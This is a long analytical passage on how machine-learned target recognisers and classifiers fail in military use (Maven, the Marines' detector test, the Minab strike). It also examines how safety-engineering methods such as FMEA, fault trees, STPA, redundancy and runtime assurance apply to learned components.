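The first case closely resembles Shaya's angle experiment. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental target-recognition program. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An operator who believed the stated confidence would have expected one wrong answer in ten and got about three in four. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He was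 a senior intelligence officer describing his own service's work, so the source is good, but 25% was a round figure in a talk, not a test result that others can examine.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in pictures from drones and satellites. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, repeats Bloomberg's figures in the present tense, although they were two years old by then. The figures are also hard to interpret because snow hides tanks from people too, so a fair comparison would be with analysts who looked at the same snowy pictures. Still, a fall from about 60%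 to less than 30% is what one would expect if the model had been trained on few pictures of snow.

The Marines' story is the weakest evidence of the three. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. He got it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA. Engineers spent six days teaching a robot's camera system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

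The story of the Marines and the detector resembles the tank legend and may also have been embellished, but unlike that legend it has a named witness from the agency that ran the test. The detector was trained on people walking and seems to have learned what walking people look like. Before training began, its engineers could have written "fails to detect a person in disguise" in a failure table. They would have had much more trouble listing the disguises that would work, and the Marines found some in a single day.

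### Ukraine and Iran

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have put far more of this software into use but have produced few figures for its accuracy. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets", and he blamed camouflage. This is a practitioner's untested estimate, and a developer may have commercial reasons for praising or criticising a method. Still, it suggests that the Marines' trick also works at scale, against an opponent whose life is at stake.

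The figures from Iran mostly concern speed. US forces there used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the platform combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which unit should strike which target. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, used the platform with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but none of these figures measures how many targets the system identified correctly.

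On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Many people have since cited the strike as a failure of AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, and the leaked accounts do not describe a learned model mistaking the school for something else.

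Early accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran suggested that AI was not the cause. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from outdated information.

Later reports give AI a larger role. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying American reporting from September, has the most detailed summary. According to this account, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. The site had once been a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main intelligence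 database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes this missed note, citing the Los Angeles Times. Some staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to flag outdated entries. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws.

The reports are not entirely consistent. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three of CNN's sources, who said that the targeting platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them to save time. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But a hand-written program that consulted the same database would have recommended it too.

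If these accounts are right, Minab is a poor example of a failure that nobody could derive from the design. An analyst studying the architecture could have seen that one intelligence system had no link to another, and asked which component checked how old an entry was. An FMEA would also normally include an alert that a hurried operator can dismiss. The learned parts of the system may still have contributed, for instance by ranking the site higher than it deserved, and outsiders cannot rule that out until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

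### Why military data are harder to get right

Shortcuts and changes of scene also affect civilian systems, as the hospital cases showed, but military developers have more trouble getting additional data. A hospital can usually get more X-rays from Indiana. Radar images of vehicles are expensive to collect even in peacetime, and Liu and colleagues add that labelling them takes specialists and that many of the images are sensitive. Developers also need vehicles that stand still while an aircraft images them from all sides. They can't arrange this with an enemy's vehicles, so they use captured, purchased or simulated ones. Simulated images differ from real ones in clutter, speckle and how the vehicle reflects radar, which gives a network new cues that will be absent in the field.

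University researchers have tried to fill the gap. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection made by the team that later ran the 2021 masking experiment. Another collection uses scale models of vehicles in a laboratory. But ATRNet-STAR, the public vehicle dataset with by far the most images, contains no military vehicles.

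Opponents make the problem worse because they react. Snow does not get deeper because a classifier is bad at snow. An enemy who notices that vehicles under netting survive will put more of them under netting, so the conditions in which the classifier fails become more common the longer the war goes on. This also spoils the use of past error rates. Suppose that a classifier misses 5% of uncovered vehicles and 60% of covered ones, and that one vehicle in ten is covered. It then misses

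0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

of them. If the enemy covers nine in ten, it misses 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 60% = 54.5%, although neither the classifier nor its accuracy on either kind of vehicle has changed. These numbers are invented, but Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting catches less than half of its targets suggests that they are not absurd.

Secrecy is a separate problem because it leaves learned military systems with few public records like those that supplied the amplifiers' failure rates. Simpson's program is known from a talk, Maven's accuracy from figures given to a journalist, and the Marines' exercise from a conversation. In July 2026 members of Congress were demanding the findings on Minab (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), which were still unpublished four months later. The armed forces may well keep better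 records in private, but a contractor or an allied army that cannot see them may have to discover the same failure again.

Some failures never enter any record, public or secret. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had pneumonia, but after an air strike somebody has to visit the site, or at least study new images, to learn whether the target was what the system had called it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards, because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Checking 1,000 targets a day is a lot of work. Without these checks, engineers also lack the answers they most need, because they can retrain a classifier on a mistake only if someone has recognised it.

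## What happens when fault trees and failure-mode analysis meet a learned component?

Suppose the air-defence team replaces the hand-written corridor rule with the learned track classifier and changes nothing else. The same three barriers protect friendly aircraft, so the fault tree keeps its structure, and the engineer only has to work out how the classifier can fail, how often, and whether it tends to fail together with the other barriers.

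### An FMEA row without a usable cause

Most of the classifier's row in the FMEA table still holds, including the failure mode, the effect and the safeguards. But in the "Cause" column, where the engineer had written that the aircraft leaves its corridor low and fast, the best she can now write is something like "track unlike the training data". That is probably true of many errors, but it doesn't tell her which friendly aircraft are in danger, because a classifier gets some unfamiliar inputs right. Shaya's network correctly identified about 23% of vehicles in new scenes, choosing among 40 types.

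The cause is the part of the row that people can act on. Once the team knew about the corridor rule's weakness, it could raise the speed limit in the rule, warn pilots not to fly around storms at low altitude, or count how often they did. The team can't take any of these steps for a trigger that nobody can describe.

She can enter some causes, such as a friendly and a hostile aircraft with identical readings, or an aircraft type that the team recorded from only one side. But she can't tell what share of the errors these entries cover. The amplifiers also had some poorly understood failures, but past records showed that these made up 5% of the total, a figure she doesn't have for the classifier.

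Published failure-mode analyses tend to list broad categories of causes. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a simplified FMEA of a medical system and reduces the causes of a wrong prediction to "hardware failure", "unstable model" and "improper input". It describes hardware failure as rare and easy to notice, so nearly every error would fall under the other two. An improper input could be anything from a corrupted file to an ordinary scan from an unfamiliar machine.

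### A failure rate that belongs to the mission

The engineer can measure how often the classifier errs on held-out tracks, but it may err far more often in the field. Kroll and Berzins expect performance in real use to be worse than any laboratory estimate, though it is difficult to know how much worse.

Shaya's results give an idea of the possible range. The network was wrong about 3.2% of vehicles in familiar scenes and 77.2% in new ones. Suppose the track classifier had the same two error rates, and let s be the share of missions that take place in new scenes. Then

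total error = (1 − s) × 3.2% + s × 77.2%

The table puts this into the fault tree, with the other two barriers unchanged at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

| Share of missions in new scenes | Classifier's total error | Friendly aircraft engaged, per million in range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| One tenth | 10.6% | 10.6 |
| Half | 40.2% | 40.2 |
| All | 77.2% | 77.2 |

The same classifier is about four times as dangerous if half of its missions are in new scenes as it is if a tenth are. As with the vehicles hidden under netting, the total depends on the mix of cases, so an engineer cannot look it up for the classifier alone. (The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since many of the network's wrong answers would not have turned a friend into an enemy.)

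The calculation also shows that more work on the classifier would help most in new scenes, which produce nearly three-quarters of all errors when they make up a tenth of missions. Halving the error rate in familiar scenes would reduce the total error rate only from 10.6% to about 9.2%, although this would look impressive in a held-out test.

Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. An amplifier, for example, fails more often in a hot cabin than in a cool one. Engineers estimate a separate rate for each condition, and a fault tree can do the same for the classifier by making its branch an OR gate over "familiar scene and error" and "new scene and error". This is a reasonable repair, but it requires the share of missions in new scenes and the error rate in those scenes. Planners could estimate the share, though the enemy has some influence on where the battery fights. The error rate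 is harder to estimate because someone has to collect data in new scenes first. Shaya's network had similar error rates among factories (76%), on city streets (78%) and in woodland (80%), so one figure might do for any new scene, but three kinds of scene from one collection are weak evidence for that.

A more general problem is that risk is usually defined as severity multiplied by a probability that is assumed not to change with time, but hostile action is more likely in war than in peace. *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), which summarizes a project for the US Navy, points this out and reports that the project searched for versions of risk analysis that allow for such changes and found none.

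Coarse scoring can hide large differences in error rate. The medical FMEA rates how often a failure occurs on a scale from under 0.01% ("unlikely") to over 5% ("inevitable"). Classifiers with total errors of 10.6% and 40.2% would both get the worst occurrence score, and so the same risk priority number if their severity and detection scores were equal.

### Does a second classifier help?

Engineers often make up for an unreliable part by adding a second one. Suppose the battery has two classifiers, each of which labels 1% of friendly aircraft hostile, and it fires only if both label the track hostile. If their errors are independent, both mislabel one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if the second classifier also mislabels 80% of the friendly aircraft that the first gets wrong, both mislabel 1% × 80% = 0.8% of friendly aircraft. That is 80 times as many, and the second classifier catches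 only a fifth of the first one's errors.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, studied this problem for self-driving cars. For two networks that each fail with a small probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The first term soon dominates. With p at 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 is enough to double the rate of joint failures.

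Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. When both networks learned from the same pictures, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. When each learned from a separate half of the pictures, it was 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs. Giving the two networks different architectures or different methods of setting their starting weights made almost no difference. If the same correlations held for classifiers that are wrong 1% of the time, two of them would fail together 57 to 74 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. This is an extrapolation, because the networks in the study misclassified about 9% to 34% of the test pictures.

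A second network also helped least when the pair was confident. The researchers sorted the test pictures into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between failures was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 or higher in the most confident. Some of those confident errors may be mislabelled pictures that both networks classified correctly. But real errors of this kind would be especially dangerous in air defence, because an operator who sees two confident classifiers agree has little reason to doubt them.

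Training can make networks fail on different inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues used a special loss function to bring the average correlation between their networks' failures down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Showing each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the group still performed well below what independent failures would allow. This suggests pairing a radar classifier with an infrared one, but the researchers caution that their toy views cannot replace experiments with physically different sensors.

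Mixing designs helped more in a larger test. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on pictures from a driving simulator. Two detectors from the same family, YOLO, were both wrong about 14.5% of objects. The most complementary pair, with quite different designs, were both wrong about 7.1%. Detectors in both pairs had average error rates of around 19%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about roughly 4% of objects at most. Using different designs therefore removed most of the shared errors beyond that level, at least in this simulator. But adding more detectors brought diminishing returns. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong about 4.4% of objects, compared with the few in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent.

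The more varied, complementary pair would protect friends better but stop fewer enemies. If the battery fires only when two classifiers agree, it lets an enemy through whenever either of them misses it. In the similar pair, at least one detector was wrong about 23% of objects, compared with 32% in the complementary pair.

If armed forces use a language model to rank targets, a second model may not catch the first one's errors, because both can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of test questions and found that, when two models were both wrong, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. Buying from two suppliers is not a reliable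 solution either. In a second data set, models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection.

Ordinary software has much the same weakness. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked separately from one specification often produced programs that failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Safety engineers should therefore never have assumed that two versions of a program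 fail independently, but with hand-written versions they can at least read both and look for a shared mistake.

She could test whether the classifiers fail independently, but this would take about as many tests as assuming independence would save. Suppose she has to show, with 95% confidence, that two classifiers fail together less than once in a million tracks. Testing the pair directly takes about 3 million tracks without a joint failure. If she could assume independence, she would only have to show that each classifier fails less than once in 1,000 tracks, which takes about 3,700 tracks per classifier without a failure. But the assumption is safe only if the correlation between their failures is no higher than about 0.001, and establishing that takes about 2.7 million tracks by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula.

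The classifier may also fail together with the identification check. The team must label every training track, and it could conveniently do so by whether the aircraft's transponder replied. Friendly aircraft with dead transponders would then be labelled hostile, and the classifier would learn to repeat the check's mistakes. If it misclassified half of such aircraft, the battery would engage 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10, or one friendly aircraft in 20,000. An engineer could discover this dependence before training by reading the labelling plan. It would be much harder to discover a dependence that arises from patterns in the tracks themselves, such as a tendency to misclassify damaged aircraft.

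### Trying the methods anyway

Several teams have applied traditional hazard analysis to learned components. Their results are useful, but mostly for finding problems around the component.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) studied this problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. With a colleague, they invented an example system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, whom they recognise using a neural network. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The team first carried out a functional hazard analysis, which lists a system's functions and rates how serious each function's failure would be. They found "no gaps" in the method's ability to identify which functions matter for safety. That makes sense, because the harm is the same whether the recognition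 program was learned or written by hand.

The Department of Defense's safety standard bases the amount of checking for each software function on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. For the most critical functions, the checks include analysis of the code itself, such as testing the effect of each condition in it. For the corridor rule, a tester would show that position, height and speed can each change the label on their own. A neural network has no such written conditions, and Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that doing all of the required checks on a learned function would probably be impossible.

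They therefore recommend giving learned functions less control over anything dangerous. They add three columns to the functional analysis, in which the team records whether a function counts as AI, why ordinary code would not do, and why a person or a conventional program cannot check its output. In the air-defence example, the extreme version of this advice is to set the classifier's probability of failure to 1. The tree then gives 1/1,000 × 1 × 1/10, or one friendly aircraft in 10,000. That is a thousand times worse than with the hand-written rule, but the engineer can defend the figure without knowing how the classifier errs. She still has to assume that a hostile label on the screen does not change how likely the operator is to stop a launch.

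Nagy and Sivapragasam produced a list of questions for the more detailed subsystem analysis. Some cover how corrupted messages from other parts of the system would affect the learned function, and whether the training data should include such messages. Others cover how the team gathered and organised the data, and how well the data represent real operations. Good answers would probably lead to a better classifier, but they would not show which inputs it still gets wrong. The trial was also undemanding, since it used a fictional system that was still under construction.

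Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, studied cases closer to the air-defence example. Five students at the Naval Postgraduate School drew fault trees for AI that advises crews in three situations: a nuclear missile attack on the United States, a drone swarm approaching a warship, and an attack on an airfield in which two AI systems give conflicting advice. They identified 29 failure modes, of which 14 concerned procedures, communication or people rather than errors in the AI's programming. Examples are outdated instructions, limited training and a crew that distrusts the AI's recommendation. An analyst can derive failures like these from the design of the wider system, whatever the learned part does.

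The remaining 15 involved the AI's programming or data, and they show the limits of a fault tree. One of them, "Meaningless patterns used for AI/ML", is a fair description of a shortcut. But an engineer should be able to look up or measure a component failure at the bottom of a fault tree, and nobody can do that for a meaningless pattern until someone has identified the pattern.

In the warship scenario, which is more specific, the ship's AI has seen many drone swarms, all of them harmless, and fails to recognise a smaller, hostile one. The students add that an enemy could send harmless swarms first to teach the AI to ignore them. This is a real triggering condition, and they found it by thinking about what the training data would contain, without training anything. But finding one condition this way doesn't show how many others they missed. The students rated the likelihood of each failure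 from low to high using their own experience, and described the risks as "unquantifiable" because the study was hypothetical.

Another approach is to apply FMEA to the steps that produce the classifier. FMEA has long had a version for processes, such as the assembly of a bicycle, and training is a process with written steps. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) did this for programs that generate pictures from text. It listed possible failures, with risk priority numbers, at several stages of development, including the processing of the training data. A few rows for the track classifier might look like this:

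| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Possible effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting tracks | Friendly tankers appear at only one height | All of them were flying in the same exercise | Classifier recognises tankers by height | Count tankers by height before training |
| Labelling tracks | Some friendly aircraft labelled hostile | Team relied on transponder replies | Classifier fails together with the identification check | Compare a sample with flight plans |
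| Choosing a model | Team picks one that does badly in new conditions | It compared only held-out accuracy | More errors in the field | Test the candidates on tracks from another region |

An engineer can identify the causes in this table, because people carry out the steps and she can find out what they did. The entries in the "Possible effect" column are less certain. A classifier trained on tankers at one height may or may not use height to recognise them, and two training runs may differ. The engineer therefore has to guess the effect of a known cause, whereas in the classifier's own row she knew the effect but not the cause. Process FMEA still seems the most useful of these attempts, because the team can fix every problem in the table before training without knowing what the classifier would have learned from it.

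There is little evidence on how well these methods work in practice. Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who assess the ethical and social risks of machine learning for their first reactions to FMEA and a newer hazard method, and concluded that both could provide a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. They also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning. Neither study measured whether an analysis prevented any failures.

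### Was FMEA ever meant to find these failures?

Khlaaf would say that the AI community should not have borrowed FMEA and fault trees, because they suit hardware with known failure rates, whereas software fails systematically. In her 2023 example, two processes in a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. A failure rate for that program, even if someone could measure it, would not help anyone find the mistake. She argues that machine learning has the same problem and makes it worse, because models are larger, more complex and less predictable. Analysing a system part by part can also miss accidents caused by interactions between the parts.

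The recalculated example supports much of this. A rate that ranges from 3.2% to 77.2% depending on the scene is very different from the average life of an amplifier. Khlaaf's description of learned models as non-deterministic is less convincing for a classifier, which normally gives the same answer for the same input. Its errors are systematic, like those of the corridor rule, but nobody can name their triggers in advance.

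Khlaaf's own paper supports a good reply to her criticism. She writes that hardware techniques such as FMEA "aim to target only component-level defects" and belong inside a wider framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system. If FMEA was never meant to uncover systematic design errors, its failure to uncover them in a learned classifier is nothing new, and the loss is smaller than it first looks. Fault trees still show how the barriers combine, and FMEA still shows what happens when one of them fails.

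The reply is right about FMEA, although some engineers, including those at NASA's Goddard center, have expected more from the method than it can provide. But the "Cause" column is still empty. When the classifier was a hand-written rule, the engineer read the rule, saw that storms could make it fail, and used the FMEA table only to record this. Nagy and Sivapragasam report that software engineers normally find such causes through code reviews and automated analysis of the code's conditions, and that neither works on a trained model. The most serious loss is therefore the methods engineers used to find the causes they recorded in FMEA.

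Khlaaf recommends starting from the hazards of the whole system and defining its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Defining this domain would also make the classifier's failure rate meaningful again. The engineer could put 3.2% into the fault tree with some confidence if the battery operated only in the kinds of scene covered by the training data and somebody could tell when it was no longer in one.

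## Can hazards be found and contained without knowing how the learned part fails?

An air-defence engineer cannot say which friendly aircraft the track classifier will label hostile, but she knows how that label would affect the rest of the system. The main reply to the claim that nobody can derive learned failures from a design starts from this knowledge. Hazards come from what a system does and how its parts connect, so an analyst can start from the harm, work down towards the parts, and assume the learned component may output anything at any time. If the rest of the system stays safe for every possible output, nobody needs to know how the component fails.

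Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) make the optimistic case in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They argue that a problem developers call an unintended consequence may have been foreseeable, even though nobody anticipated it. Their example is an app that uses a language model to recommend hiking trails. They treated the model as a part that might ignore instructions or get facts wrong. With help from another language model, GPT-4o, they listed 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50, including recommending trails in dangerous conditions. They did not need to know why the app's model makes mistakes, though the list may be incomplete.

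### STPA on an uncrewed scout

Hong and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards by looking for unsafe commands rather than broken parts. A hypothetical uncrewed vehicle that drives ahead of an army unit can illustrate the method. Its learned recogniser picks out enemy vehicles in camera images and reports them to an operator, who can order artillery to fire.

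The analyst begins with the losses, which are the outcomes that nobody involved will accept. Here they include civilian deaths and a surprise attack on the unit. She uses each loss to derive hazards, such as artillery firing where there are civilians. She then turns each hazard into a constraint, in this case that the artillery must not fire there.

Next she draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The operator sends routes to the vehicle and fire orders to the guns. The vehicle sends back its position, its pictures and the recogniser's labels.

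In the third step she asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA has a standard list of four ways, which the table applies to the order to fire.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator does not order fire on a tank that is about to attack the unit |
| Somebody gives it | The operator orders fire on a school bus |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator orders fire after the tank has left and a bus has stopped in its place |
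| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The guns go on firing after civilians have come within range |

So far the analyst has not needed to know anything about the recogniser, and the table would be the same if the reports came from a soldier with binoculars.

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, an operator might order fire on a school bus because the vehicle's reports have no timestamps and the operator acts on one that is ten minutes old. The vehicle might instead have lost its satellite signal and reported the wrong position, or the operator's screen might show the label "tank" but not the picture. The analyst can find all of these problems in the design documents and see a possible fix for each. This step is good for finding problems like the outdated record that investigators reportedly blamed for the Minab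 strike.

But the recogniser might also have called the bus a tank. The analyst can write that down without knowing anything about the model, but she also needs to say when it would happen, and she can't. It might happen at dusk, or when the bus is muddy, or when the camera sees it from behind. The "Cause" column of the FMEA has the same gap, although with STPA she has already found several other ways the bus could be hit.

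The US Army is interested in the method for much the same reasons. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing by Mutuel from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, recommends STPA as a supplement to existing analyses. STPA can cover hazards that arise without a failure, as well as human contributions that come from training or doctrine rather than the equipment. The office tried it on plans for future helicopters and the drones they would launch, and found interfaces missing from the design. Mutuel concludes that such analyses are "not a complete solution" for AI, and does not say how many of the problems found concerned a learned component.

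### Taking the analysis inside the model

Some researchers have tried to extend STPA to the learned part itself. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two analysed the system's development as well as its operation. None looked inside the model or analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

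The same researchers proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and the layers of the network to the control structure. They tried it on an emergency brake controlled by a neural network trained with rewards in simulation. One unsafe action they found was a developer writing an incomplete reward, for example by leaving out a secondary goal. This is useful because someone can review the reward before training starts, and an analysis of the finished car would not have included the developer's mistake.

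The findings about the network itself are vaguer. One explanation for a wrong braking signal is that the "model's generalisation ability is inadequate", and the recommended fix is to vary the training data more. That is reasonable advice for almost any model, but it doesn't tell an engineer which obstacle the car will fail to brake for. The researchers rated the hazard coverage of their own method, DeepSTPA, as comprehensive and that of ordinary STPA as partial. They also rated DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low.

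An older method, Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), has the same problem. Chemical engineers use it to look for ways a plant could depart from its design. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with properties of each part, so "no" and "flow" prompt them to ask what would happen if a pipe were empty. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory partly funded the work. The paper applies the method at three levels (the whole robot, the development of the model, and the model's inner workings) and adds guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed".

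The analysis becomes less specific as it gets closer to the model. For the whole robot, the guide word "no" led to the problem of the camera sending no data. The robot may then drift off course, and an acoustic guidance system could take over. For the development process, "wrong" led to labelling mistakes, which people can check for. Inside the model, the published examples include "wrong outputs" caused by "wrong hyperparameter setting", where a hyperparameter is a training choice such as the size of the steps. The researchers also hoped to connect the three levels with probabilities, but the ones they give are only illustrative, and they say that how to do this in practice is an open problem.

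### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers face a similar problem. Their standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers accidents in which no part is broken and the software works as designed. A camera can work perfectly and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and calls for reducing the hazardous ones, both known and unknown.

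This describes the track classifier well. When it classifies a friendly aircraft with external fuel tanks as hostile, it has no fault in the ordinary sense, because it is carrying out its calculation correctly. But a category for unknown hazardous situations does not identify any of them. Developers still have to search for them, and the standard is useful mainly because it requires them to search even when everything appears to be working.

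They can narrow the search by limiting the system to an operational design domain. In Khlaaf's example, a car's safety on a highway in clear weather is no evidence that it is safe in a city or in a storm. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, never aircraft in general. She proposes extending the idea from cars to all AI systems, including general-purpose models, by specifying details such as the application and the people who will use it.

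For the air-defence battery, the domain might specify a region, a maximum rainfall and the types of aircraft in the training data. The battery can check the first two with a satellite receiver and a rain gauge. The third is harder to check, because the battery would first have to identify the aircraft, which it may not do reliably if the type is missing from the training data. The enemy also has no reason to keep its attacks within the domain.

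### Noticing that the system has left its domain

A system could use a second learned model to detect when it has left its domain, but the detector makes errors too. The National Academies recommend training such a detector on examples from all around the edge of the domain. Its designers also have to choose how sensitive to make it, because a detector that misses very few departures may raise so many false alarms that people stop using the system.

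Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still. A network tends to represent only the features it needed for its training task, so it may not detect an object that differs in some other way. If the scout vehicle's recogniser never had to tell trucks with a red cross from trucks without one, it may not represent the marking at all, and it will then treat a field ambulance as an ordinary truck and raise no alarm. The National Academies point out that testing such a detector means assuming that the unfamiliar objects in the test are typical of those it will meet later, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

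An imperfect detector is still worth having. Take Shaya's error rates again, 3.2% in familiar scenes and 77.2% in new ones, and suppose that half of 100 missions are in new scenes. If a detector notices nine out of ten new scenes, hands them to a human analyst and never gives a false alarm, the network keeps the 50 missions in familiar scenes and 5 in new ones, and its error rate is

(50 × 3.2% + 5 × 77.2%) / 55 = 9.9%

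This rate is a quarter of the 40.2% expected without the detector, but still three times the rate in familiar scenes. Most of the remaining errors come from the five missions the detector missed. An engineer would also have to trust the figure of nine out of ten, which testers could have measured only on the kinds of new scene they thought to include.

### Runtime assurance

It is easier to monitor whether a system is near a physical limit than whether its situation is familiar. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller, which may be learned, and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. The system also needs a simple backup that can always bring it to safety.

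The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a jet is diving at an angle θ of 30 degrees and a speed v of 250 metres a second, and the backup may pull up with a load n of at most 4 g. If the speed stays constant and the pull-up starts at once, the jet levels out after losing

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)] ≈ 280 metres

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A monitor that waited until the jet was 100 metres above the minimum height would be too late. It therefore has to ask whether the backup could still save the aircraft from its present state, not just whether the aircraft is currently within its limits.

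Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that does this. It continually simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin, h, by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

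The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At a margin of zero, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. When λ is 0.3, the aircraft follows a blend of 70% of the pilot's command and 30% of the backup's.

The mathematics guarantees that an aircraft that starts in a safe state stays in one. The guarantee holds for any pilot, human or learned, whose commands meet a mild smoothness condition, so an engineer does not need a list of the pilot's failure modes. This is the strongest form of the reply, and it seems right to me for flight limits.

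The guarantee applies to simplified equations that treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. The researchers therefore also ran 14 tests on a modified F-16, over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the system's limits. The aircraft stayed above the floor of 18,700 feet and below the ceiling of 22,700 feet. The measured load briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command. No learned pilot flew in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper on a related method, put a neural network in control, but only in simulation. It concludes that developing suitable backups needs much more research.

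The Department of Defense's test guidebook describes another kind of monitor, which checks whether the model itself is dependable at a given moment. It might test whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. Such a monitor has the same weakness as a detector of unfamiliar objects. The guidebook also warns that runtime assurance adds failure modes. Testers have to verify that the monitor reacts in time, that switching between controllers works, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue and response time.

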